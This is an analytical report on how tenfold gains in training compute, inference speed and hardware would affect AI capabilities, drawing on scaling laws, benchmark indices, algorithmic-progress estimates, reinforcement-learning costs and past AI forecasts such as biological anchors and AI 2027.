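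Developers can spend extra compute on a larger model or on more data. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the compute required is proportional to the product of the two. The 2020 study recommended spending most of any increase on parameters, which for ten times the compute means 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the two should grow equally, so each should increase by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction was worth a 3.7-fold increase in compute for a typical notable model of 2023.

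### Is there enough data?

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That much compute, spent on a single pass through text at Chinchilla's ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, would train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. Ten times the compute would require 130 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text existed, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. That is probably enough for one tenfold increase, but a second would require about 410 trillion.

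In practice, developers need more data than this because they prefer smaller models, which are cheaper to run, and train them for longer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, say that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" relative to Chinchilla's rule. If that means 100 times as many tokens per parameter, a run with Grok 4's training compute would already need 410 trillion tokens, and one with ten times as much compute would need 1,300 trillion.

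Developers can train on the same text several times, but Patel and Han warn that dozens of repeats work worse than a larger dataset of lower average quality. Developers also use models to generate synthetic text. Patel and Han did not test how well this works and consider it a crucial open question. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages will slow AI progress but are unlikely to stop it from accelerating. A shortage of text seems more likely to reduce the benefit of a single tenfold increase in compute than to eliminate it.

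### From loss to ability

Researchers also compare training compute with test scores, because a lower loss doesn't show directly which tasks a model can do. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models and their scores on MMLU-Pro, and found that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). That would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69, but a score of 90 per cent only to 95.

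The same improvement therefore looks large on a test of medium difficulty and small on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It gives each model a capability c and each test a difficulty d and a slope a, then chooses the values that best fit

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

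A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on that test. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the method can compare two models that have no test in common. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 points a year before then. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared that month. If growing compute explained all the recent progress, a tenfold increase in compute would raise the best score by about 20 points, equal to 1.4 years of progress at the recent rate.

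### How much of the progress comes from compute

Ho and colleagues isolated the effect of compute in three generations of Llama by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. Converted to the index's current scale, their results imply that ten times the compute adds 10 points in the first generation, 11 in Llama 2 and 7 in Llama 3.1. The average is about 9 points, less than half of the naive figure.

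At the recent pace, the frontier gains 9 points in eight months. Nine points is roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026. Ho and colleagues also relate capability to the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. By their formula, a 9-point gain makes that length about four times as long.

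The 9-point figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 models, all much less capable than today's best. Meta trained the Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on the same amount of data, so their compute differs tenfold, and they score 15 points apart on the current index. Scores for the Llama 3.1 models suggest that the benefit shrinks with size. They rise by 10 points from 8 billion parameters to 70 billion, but by only 3.5 from 70 billion to 405 billion. The second increase is equivalent to less than 5 points for ten times the compute, though each score is uncertain by several points.

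The slow progress before reasoning models also suggests that ten times the compute adds fewer than 9 points. If it added 9, fivefold growth in compute each year would add 6.3 points. That would explain the whole 6-point annual rise at the time without any contribution from better algorithms and data, which were certainly improving. Either compute added less, or training compute for the record-setting models grew more slowly than the overall trend.

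The index also has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 needn't be the same improvement as one from 115 to 130. Nine points at the frontier may therefore represent a different amount of improvement from nine points between two Llama models.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Another way to correct the 20-point figure is to estimate how fast better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. If the need falls by a factor of g each year while training compute grows fivefold, the combined effect is like a 5g-fold increase in compute. Then

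points from ten times the compute = 14 × ln 10/(ln 5 + ln g)

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects many of the estimates of g. The table shows what the formula gives for some of them.

| Estimate | Factor per year (g) | What it covers | Points from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6 | Public model designs and web text, 2019–2025 | 16 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Mainly model designs, 2012–2023 | 14 |
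| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 3 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 12 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1–50) | Mostly pretraining | 9 (6–20) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 (2–50) | All training | 8 (6–14) |

The first three rows probably overstate the effect of compute, because they leave out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training algorithm rewards its successes. The last row includes it, but Epoch AI describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". Developers publish little about the compute they use after pretraining. The 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good algorithms at any given time, and one critic of the study, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

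Some much higher estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, found that it falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Developers who are catching up can train on the output of better models, a method that doesn't help the leading developer. Scher's estimates vary widely by capability level, from about twofold a year to 30,000-fold.

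Other researchers think even a threefold annual gain is too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 LessWrong analysis, estimates that the total gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 is less than tenfold, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Its author has no experience of training language models, but usefully warns against double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60 to 40 per cent, and its engineers bring it back to 60. Counting the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain on top of the new chips would count the same compute twice. The same applies when engineers adapt training to a chip's shorter number formats, since the chip's specifications already include that gain.

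The analysis applies its account to nanochat, a small model that matched OpenAI's GPT-2 seven years later at a 600th of the training cost. It suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software tuning 2.5 and better data 8. These multiply to 600, but the split is a guess chosen to show that the account is plausible.

Patel and Han tested the role of data by training small models with each year's published designs and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. From 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. This supports Millidge's (2025) argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. But careful data selection may help large models less, because they have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

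### Algorithms that need scale

In the formula, compute and algorithms are separate factors, but some algorithms help more as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the type of network it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these results to about 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023, gives a gap of several hundredfold.

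If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them larger, each new model would have beaten an LSTM by a wider margin. A study that used the LSTM as its baseline would have recorded steady algorithmic progress, even without any new algorithms after the switch. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a 3,360-fold total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023. In logarithmic terms, 88 per cent of it comes from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, both of which matter more at larger scale. The other changes they tested produced a combined gain of less than tenfold.

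If this is right, past studies credited algorithms with gains that depended on growing compute, and ten times the compute is worth more than their estimates of g imply. But the evidence is thin. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and the researchers extrapolated the results by four or more orders of magnitude. They might also have found a smaller gap if they had tuned the LSTM as thoroughly as others have tuned Transformers. Epoch AI adds that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need scale do.

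*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capability depends on the quality of the algorithms, A, and the training compute, T. Capability equals A × T when T is larger than A, and T² when A is larger. Ten times the compute would then give a 100-fold gain to a developer with better algorithms than its compute can exploit, but only a tenfold gain to one with weaker algorithms. The paper also offers another explanation for the results of Gundlach and colleagues. Developers may have chosen algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might find others that work better with the compute they had.

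More compute also helps researchers find better algorithms. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale, so developers have to test them on large models. If hardware became ten times better, developers could do a larger final training run and also run ten times as many experiments. The 9-point estimate leaves out this benefit, and nobody has measured it well.

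### Will compute matter less from now on?

The annual gain on the index rose from 6 points to 14, although training compute was growing no faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the change to reasoning models, which combined more reinforcement learning with more computation per answer. Three of the paper's four measures accelerated, all of them concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. Developers therefore seem to have found a better use for their compute, at least for some kinds of work.

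AI might also make compute less important by improving algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems that do AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress, estimates of which differ by about a factor of ten. But the model doesn't account for how a shortage of compute for experiments and training runs could slow progress, and better hardware would ease that shortage.

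Other evidence suggests that compute will remain important. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of frontier models to training compute. The compute used to train the best models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period their data cover, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. However, their data end in March 2025, so they provide little evidence about reasoning models.

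Reinforcement learning itself depends on large models. Millidge notes that it started to work once models were good enough to solve some of the problems they attempted, since a model that always fails gives the algorithm nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, especially to generate those attempts, so it is sensitive to inference speed. At first, developers could expand it quickly by moving existing machines from other work. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warned that progress may slow once reinforcement learning has caught up with the compute available. After that, it could grow only as fast as developers' total compute, and a tenfold hardware gain would matter more than it does now. The index showed no such slowdown up to June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162, almost exactly on the trend.

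## What would ten times faster or cheaper inference change?

Tenfold cheaper inference might improve the best models' results by as much as five or six months of recent progress did, mainly on tasks where a model can check its own work. Tenfold faster inference would roughly halve the time agents need for many tasks, and could make reinforcement learning two to five times as fast. AI research as a whole would gain less, because experiments also need time and computing power.

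Most of the tenfold gains shown so far, such as those of wafer-scale chips, are in speed for a single user.

### Cheaper tokens

A model can use extra tokens to reason for longer, test and correct its work, or make several attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the token budget per task from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering by about 25 per cent. In its tests of hacking skills, agents solved around 8 per cent of the tasks only when they had budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

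In those hacking tests, each doubling of the number of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A tenfold price cut would pay for about 3.3 doublings, but getting the same improvement again would take another tenfold cut. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, so an attempt that uses 100 million tokens costs at most $1,000. A tenfold price cut would lower that to at most $100.

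MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that matching a model's performance with a tenth of its training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. At that rate, ten times the inference compute improves performance as much as about 5.2 times the training compute. If ten times the training compute adds 9 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ten times the inference compute adds 6.4, which the best models now gain in five and a half months.

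This is probably an upper estimate. MIRI also found that performance stops improving beyond some number of tokens, although that number has grown with newer models. Customers with valuable problems can already pay for ten times as many tokens, so a price cut would mostly help with problems that aren't worth the current price.

Extra tokens help much less when a model can't verify its answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model reached its best score within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, combining three of a model's attempts changed its score by at most half a point. Using the answer key to pick the best attempt added 4.5 points, so the attempts contained better answers, but the model had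 no way to identify them.

Longer reasoning can even reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and found that accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. Both models are much weaker than current ones, which probably peak later.

Prices are also falling quickly without a new kind of chip. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna at half the price of their predecessors or less, and credited better inference and caching. Since the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, a tenfold hardware gain would bring future prices forward by 12 to 17 months.

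### Faster tokens

Speed matters when each step depends on the one before. A coding agent, for example, writes code, runs it and reads the result before deciding what to do next. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) estimates how long such a task takes by adding up the time spent generating tokens, reading prompts, running tools and waiting on the network.

Suppose a task takes ten hours, of which the agent spends four waiting for tools and six generating tokens. Generating tokens ten times faster would cut the six hours to 0.6 and the whole task to 4.6 hours, making it 2.2 times as fast. Even instant generation would make it only 2.5 times as fast. If waiting took up 10 per cent of the original time, generating tokens ten times faster would make the task 5.3 times as fast.

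Developers can shorten some of the other parts too. While preparing Codex-Spark, OpenAI cut the overhead of each exchange between its servers and the user's computer by 80 per cent, and halved the delay before the first token.

### Reinforcement learning

Inference is also part of training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model attempts each problem in a batch several times, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and the updated model generates the next batch of attempts.

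One common method gives each attempt the weight

advantage = (its score − the group's average score)/standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the others score 0, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, although generating the attempts took just as much compute.

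The share of time spent on generation depends on how long the attempts are. The table combines measurements by Gholipour and colleagues with figures from *DORA* (2026), *SortedRL* (2026) and *History Rhymes* (2025), and uses Amdahl's law to calculate the effect of generating ten times faster.

| Source and setting | Share spent on generation | Speedup of the whole loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues, fairly short answers | 49% | 1.8 times |
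| *DORA*, large-scale training | 50–80% | 1.8–3.6 times |
| *SortedRL*, up to 16,000 tokens | 70% | 2.7 times |
| *History Rhymes*, code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% | 4.1 times |
| *History Rhymes*, mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | 5.5 times |
| *History Rhymes*, 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% | over 6.9 times |

Results from real training support these estimates. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, reports that generation became twice as fast when a small model drafted tokens for the large one to check. The whole training loop became 1.7 times as fast, which implies that generation had taken about 82 per cent of the time. A tenfold gain in generation speed would then make the loop 3.8 times as fast.

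More chips are a poor substitute for faster ones here. In the simplest version of the loop, training can't continue until the longest attempt finishes. An attempt of 32,000 tokens takes 11 minutes at 50 tokens per second, however many other attempts are running on other chips. *Part II* (2025), which describes a training system called ROLL Flash, notes that extra GPUs shorten these long attempts only marginally. The system instead lets generation and training overlap, so chips spend less time idle. But some attempts then come from an older version of the model, which can make training less stable.

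Wafer-scale chips could be useful for the longest attempts, since only a few sequences are still running at the end of each step. But using them alongside GPUs could worsen a problem Gholipour and colleagues warn about, in which generation and training software calculate slightly different probabilities from identical weights, distorting the updates.

The effect on training as a whole would be smaller. Suppose a developer uses half of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and 70 per cent of that for generation. If generation became ten times cheaper, the same budget would buy about 1.5 times as much training. At the current rate, training compute grows by that much in less than three months.

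### What customers pay for speed

In February 2026, Anthropic launched a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran at 2.5 times the normal speed for six times the normal price, or $150 per million output tokens (Willison 2026). Xie and colleagues report that this mode made up 80 per cent of their firm's AI spending in April, when that spending peaked at a rate of $10 million a year. Many of their engineers refused to move to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode.

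A rough calculation shows why. At 40 tokens per second, Opus 4.6 took 42 minutes to write 100,000 tokens and cost $2.50. In fast mode, at 100 tokens per second, it took 17 minutes and cost $15. Ignoring input costs, the customer paid an extra $12.50 to save 25 minutes. That is $30 per hour saved, which is less than a software engineer costs per hour. The fast mode later slowed to about 70 tokens per second, which raised the price per hour saved to $42.

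The premium for speed has since shrunk. In May, Anthropic launched a fast mode for Opus 4.8 at twice the standard price, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, and it charges the same multiple for Opus 5.5. OpenAI charges twice the standard price for GPT-6 Astra in fast mode and half the standard price for customers who can wait, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower premiums may reflect competition or lower serving costs, so they don't show that customers value speed less.

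Speed matters most when a person is waiting. Anthropic recommends its fast mode for live debugging and rapid changes to code, and its standard mode for long autonomous tasks. If agents work alone for longer, more demand may shift from fast tokens to cheap ones.

Some customers also accept a weaker model in return for speed. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex that OpenAI released on Cerebras hardware in February, generates more than 1,000 tokens per second. It scored 58.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, against 77.3 per cent for the full model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*. OpenAI said at the time that GPUs still produced the most cost-effective tokens for general use.

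By August, OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, on Cerebras machines. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) lists the service's speed as up to 14 times the standard. In October, according to Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026), the company launched an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra that runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times the standard speed. The two figures are for different models, but they suggest that GPUs can provide much of the speed that customers want from Cerebras's wafer-scale chips.

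### Could fast chips give one company a decisive lead?

In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the essayist Gwern considers what would happen if training became mostly serial. Developers now train on huge batches, which they can divide among many thousands of GPUs. A better method might need billions of small steps, each depending on the last. For instance, the training program might create the most useful next example, learn from it and discard it. Perhaps a hundred GPUs could work on such a run, and adding more would slow it down.

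The company with the fastest single machine would then have an enormous advantage. If the best run took half a year on a chip that completes each step in 1 millisecond, a rival whose GPUs take 50 milliseconds per step would need 25 years. Gwern saw Cerebras as the only company with a suitable chip, and suggested that a developer spending $100 billion on GPUs should spend at least $100 million on access to Cerebras hardware as insurance. Gwern put the probability of this scenario below 25 per cent.

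The length of the lead depends on the 50-fold gap, which nobody has demonstrated for training. With a tenfold gap, the rival would need five years. With a 1.75-fold gap, the ratio between OpenAI's two Ultrafast speedups, it would need ten and a half months.

Memory is another obstacle. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chip must also store gradients and running averages, so a wafer with 44 gigabytes could hold fewer than 3 billion parameters. A larger model would need several wafers or external memory, and the wafer's slow links would then delay every training step.

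Training has also shifted so far toward reinforcement learning, which produces many independent attempts that can run in parallel, and Gwern expects GPU clusters to remain useful for that kind of work. But the steps of reinforcement learning are still partly serial, so a company with much faster chips could gain a smaller lead of the same kind by finishing this stage of training two to five times faster.

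A lasting lead would also require that rivals can't buy the same machines. Cerebras sells to several large companies, although OpenAI has an option on more of Cerebras's capacity, which resembles the insurance that Gwern recommended. A decisive lead seems much less likely than 25 per cent, because it needs both a new training method and hardware that rivals can't copy or buy.

Faster inference could also matter after training. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern guesses that a programming task that took a Cerebras machine 1.5 seconds could eventually take 10 milliseconds, with shorter reasoning, smaller models and more specialised chips. In some contests, such as high-frequency trading, a faster system can beat a more intelligent one.

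### Automated AI research

If AI systems did most AI research, cheaper inference would let more of them work at once, while faster inference would let each one work more quickly. A given multiple of speed would help more than the same multiple of researchers, because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and wait for each other's results. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* discusses a harsh version of this penalty, in which multiplying the number of researchers by n helps only as much as multiplying their speed by n^0.4. Having ten times as many researchers would then be worth a 2.5-fold increase in speed.

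Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which neither input can fully replace the other:

pace of progress = (0.5 × labour^(−0.4) + 0.5 × compute^(−0.4))^(−2.5)

Both inputs equal 1 today. The table holds compute for experiments at that level and assumes that AI does all the research.

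| Change | Effective labour | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens ten times cheaper, so ten times as many AI researchers | 2.5 | 1.5 times |
| Tokens ten times faster | 10 | 2.4 times |
| Unlimited labour | No limit | 5.7 times |

The exponent of −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing, so it is weak evidence about AI research. In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one commenter objected that computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either input useless. A reader replied that the real constraint is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, which hasn't grown in the same way.

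If the reader is right, inference-only chips would help mainly by freeing GPUs for experiments. OpenAI expects its Ultrafast mode to let researchers complete several times a day a cycle that used to involve running experiments overnight. That can work for small experiments, but faster tokens don't shorten a long training run. An agent that spends 80 per cent of its time waiting for such runs would finish only 1.2 times as fast if it generated tokens ten times faster.

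Extra tokens also don't guarantee better research. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents tasked with improving other language models. Those that used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens got better results on easy tests. On the hardest test, a mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agents used the tokens to refine their initial approach, although they needed a different one.

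## How have AI forecasts treated hardware, and could AI speed up chip design?

The main AI forecasts have slightly underestimated hardware growth, though the best known of them erred most on algorithms. A sudden tenfold hardware gain would bring the dates in most such forecasts forward by one to two years. AI already does some chip design work. If it did most of the research, chips could improve several times faster, but factories would still take years to build.

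### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI capable of transforming the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain. From this she predicted when a developer could afford the training. Her median prediction was about 2050.

Cotra's forecast tracked effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. She assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, so performance per dollar would grow 1.32-fold a year. Her ceiling for operations per dollar was 2.5 million times the level she expected in 2025, though she didn't model particular new designs. She expected prices to fall for so long mainly because technologies such as optical computing might arrive.

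Her growth rate was close to Epoch AI's long-run estimate of 1.35-fold a year, but her starting level was too low. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025. A training run on H100s that performs 5 × 10²⁶ operations for $270 million gets 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, or roughly twice her figure once the cost of servers, networks and buildings is included.

The error in forecasting algorithmic progress was much larger. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, while Epoch estimates that they improved threefold a year. Underestimating algorithms by that much has the same effect as missing a tenfold hardware gain every 2.8 years. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and wrote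 that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Epoch's estimate is uncertain, but even the low estimates of algorithmic progress exceed hers.

Professional forecasters did worse than Cotra on hardware. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with forecasts that "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, made in a 2022 tournament. Their median forecast implied that the price of compute would halve only every 4.1 years. They also expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion by 2025. Her figure was about twice the true cost of a frontier run, and theirs was less than a tenth of it.

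### Forecasts from transistors

A 2021 essay on Moore's law and AI considered what physics would allow. It argued that transistor density had doubled every 2.5 years for half a century, despite repeated predictions that this would stop, and that an industry roadmap left room for another 20-fold improvement in GPUs by about 2028. After that, manufacturers could stack layers of logic and replace DRAM with denser memory.

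Density has since fallen well behind that roadmap. Nvidia's GPUs had about 50 million transistors per square millimetre in 2021, and the GB300 has about 130 million. Density would have to increase nearly eightfold again to reach the roadmap's billion by 2028, while TSMC's plans imply that it will about double over a decade. No new type of memory has replaced DRAM in AI accelerators either.

The essay also considered wafer-scale chips. It estimated that $10 billion could buy 100,000 of them, at $100,000 each, if Cerebras produced them in large numbers. The parts for Cerebras's CS-3 system now cost about $450,000. The essay gave no dates for most of the possibilities it described, so its broader claim that physics leaves plenty of room for better hardware may still be right.

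In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch made a more exact forecast by modelling GPU speed as a function of transistor size and the number of cores. They predicted that GPUs would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, unless a new technology replaced conventional transistors.

That limit is still untested, but some of the gains in AI hardware have come from sources the model leaves out. Nvidia rates the P100 at about 10.6 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and the B300 at about 75 trillion, a sevenfold gain in nine years. By Epoch's measure, which includes matrix units and numbers with fewer bits, performance rose about 200-fold. An accurate forecast of transistors can therefore miss most of the progress that matters to AI.

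### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate AI research within a few years. Its hardware assumptions come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which extends existing trends. Dean expected the work chips do per unit of silicon to grow 1.35-fold a year, and the amount of silicon factories produce for AI to grow 1.65-fold. The world's stock of AI compute would then grow about 2.25-fold a year, and the leading company's would grow 3.4-fold because its share would also rise.

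Dean correctly identified advanced packaging and HBM as the main bottlenecks. His forecast for the leading company has also been accurate so far. He estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 460,000 H100s at the end of 2024, which implies 1.6 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch's estimate of 1.7 million.

Dean's forecast for the whole world was too low. He expected the stock of compute to roughly double in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. He expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts of power by the end of that year, half of what Epoch estimates the chips sold by then would need. Growth has continued since. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, as much as Dean estimated for all AI chips made in 2023.

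Compute grew faster than the AI 2027 scenario had suggested, but AI capabilities grew more slowly. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, puts progress in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

They now also expect hardware growth to slow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work and follows the AI Futures Project's newer assumptions, estimates that global AI compute is growing 2.2-fold a year today. It projects that growth will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest features on chips. Sales data so far show less of a slowdown. In October, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* still put growth in new capacity at 2.5-fold a year.

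### GATE

*GATE*, Epoch's 2025 economic model, treats hardware progress as a result of research spending, so users can change it. By default, performance per dollar initially grows by 27.5 per cent a year. That is well below the recent rate of 49 per cent, or about 40 per cent without the gain from 4-bit numbers.

The model assumes conventional transistors and slows progress as chips approach a ceiling 100,000 times above today's performance per dollar. This ceiling is optimistic because it combines Ho and colleagues' physical limit with very cheap electricity and leaves out the price of the chip, which is now far larger than the cost of electricity. Users can raise or lower the ceiling 100-fold, but the model has no separate term for optical or analogue hardware.

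The table converts each forecast into the time hardware would take to improve tenfold.

| Forecast or estimate | Growth per year | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 18% | 13.6 |
| *GATE*, 2025 | 27.5% | 9.5 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 32% | 8.3 |
| Dean, 2025 (per unit of silicon) | 35% | 7.7 |
| Epoch, measured for 2023–2025 | 49% | 5.8 |

An older Epoch AI study of GPU prices came closer than most of these forecasts. Epoch found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years (40 per cent growth a year) for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used, and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs of all kinds. Forecasters who used a trend for general-purpose GPUs were therefore likely to underestimate progress in AI hardware.

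### How far a tenfold gain moves a forecast

In a model that measures progress in effective compute, a sudden tenfold hardware gain makes each level arrive ln 10/ln G years earlier, where G is the annual growth factor of effective compute. The table applies this formula without rerunning any of the models, and assumes that every developer gets the full gain at once.

| Growth in effective compute | Time saved by a tenfold gain |
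|---|---|
| 10.7-fold a year (recent rate) | 12 months |
| 3.6-fold a year (Cotra's assumption) | 22 months |
| 1.9-fold a year (compute grows 1.25-fold and algorithms 1.5-fold) | 44 months |

Tom Davidson's 2023 model extended Cotra's by including AI's own contribution to research, and gave a median date of 2043 for artificial general intelligence. Astral Codex Ten reports that correcting the model's growth rates to Epoch's moves the date to 2030, 13 years earlier. Adding a tenfold hardware gain would bring it forward by only one more year.

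The AI Futures Project has published a similar test for slower progress. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario's rapid takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers delays it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A tenfold hardware gain matters most in forecasts of slow progress, where it replaces several years of growth. In forecasts that put advanced AI before 2030, a new design would probably spread too late to affect the date.

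Capabilities can also jump without a hardware surprise. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by November 2026, 12 points above Claude Fable 5's score in June (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Ten times the training compute would probably add about 9 points.

All these models assume that advanced AI requires a certain amount of effective compute, and their estimates of that amount may be wrong. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method back to Hans Moravec, who compared computers with the brain and predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Effective compute improves on Moravec's approach by including algorithms, but nobody knows how much of it advanced AI requires. If an estimate is off by several orders of magnitude, that error would matter far more than one tenfold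 gain in chips.

### Is one FLOP/s trend still enough?

In 2026, some researchers who study the regulation of AI hardware argued that forecasters should stop relying on a single trend in FLOP/s. Their first objection is that the trend tracks chips' peak speed, while well-tuned workloads typically use only 35 to 50 per cent of it. Better software can therefore increase the compute available to AI without changing the trend.

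The other objection is that chip designs have diverged. A chart of HBM bandwidth, for example, leaves out Groq's and Cerebras's machines, which use no HBM. Each design also has its own bottleneck, which is SRAM density for Groq and often utilisation for GPUs. The critics would forecast each type separately and revise the forecast when engineers remove a bottleneck.

Even for conventional GPUs, the accuracy of Dean's forecast depends on how operations are counted. Dean expected the average chip made in 2026 to do 1.64 times as much work per unit of silicon as an H100. The B300, which uses about twice as much silicon as the H100, does 1.7 times as much work per unit if 4-bit operations are counted in proportion to their bit length, as in Epoch's measure. The forecast looks very accurate by that measure but much too high in 16-bit arithmetic, where the B300 does only 1.1 times as much work per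 unit.

For inference, the critics have a strong case. In Li's index, each unit of computing capacity did about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If that growth continued, a forecast based on computing capacity alone would be too low by a factor of about ten after four years.

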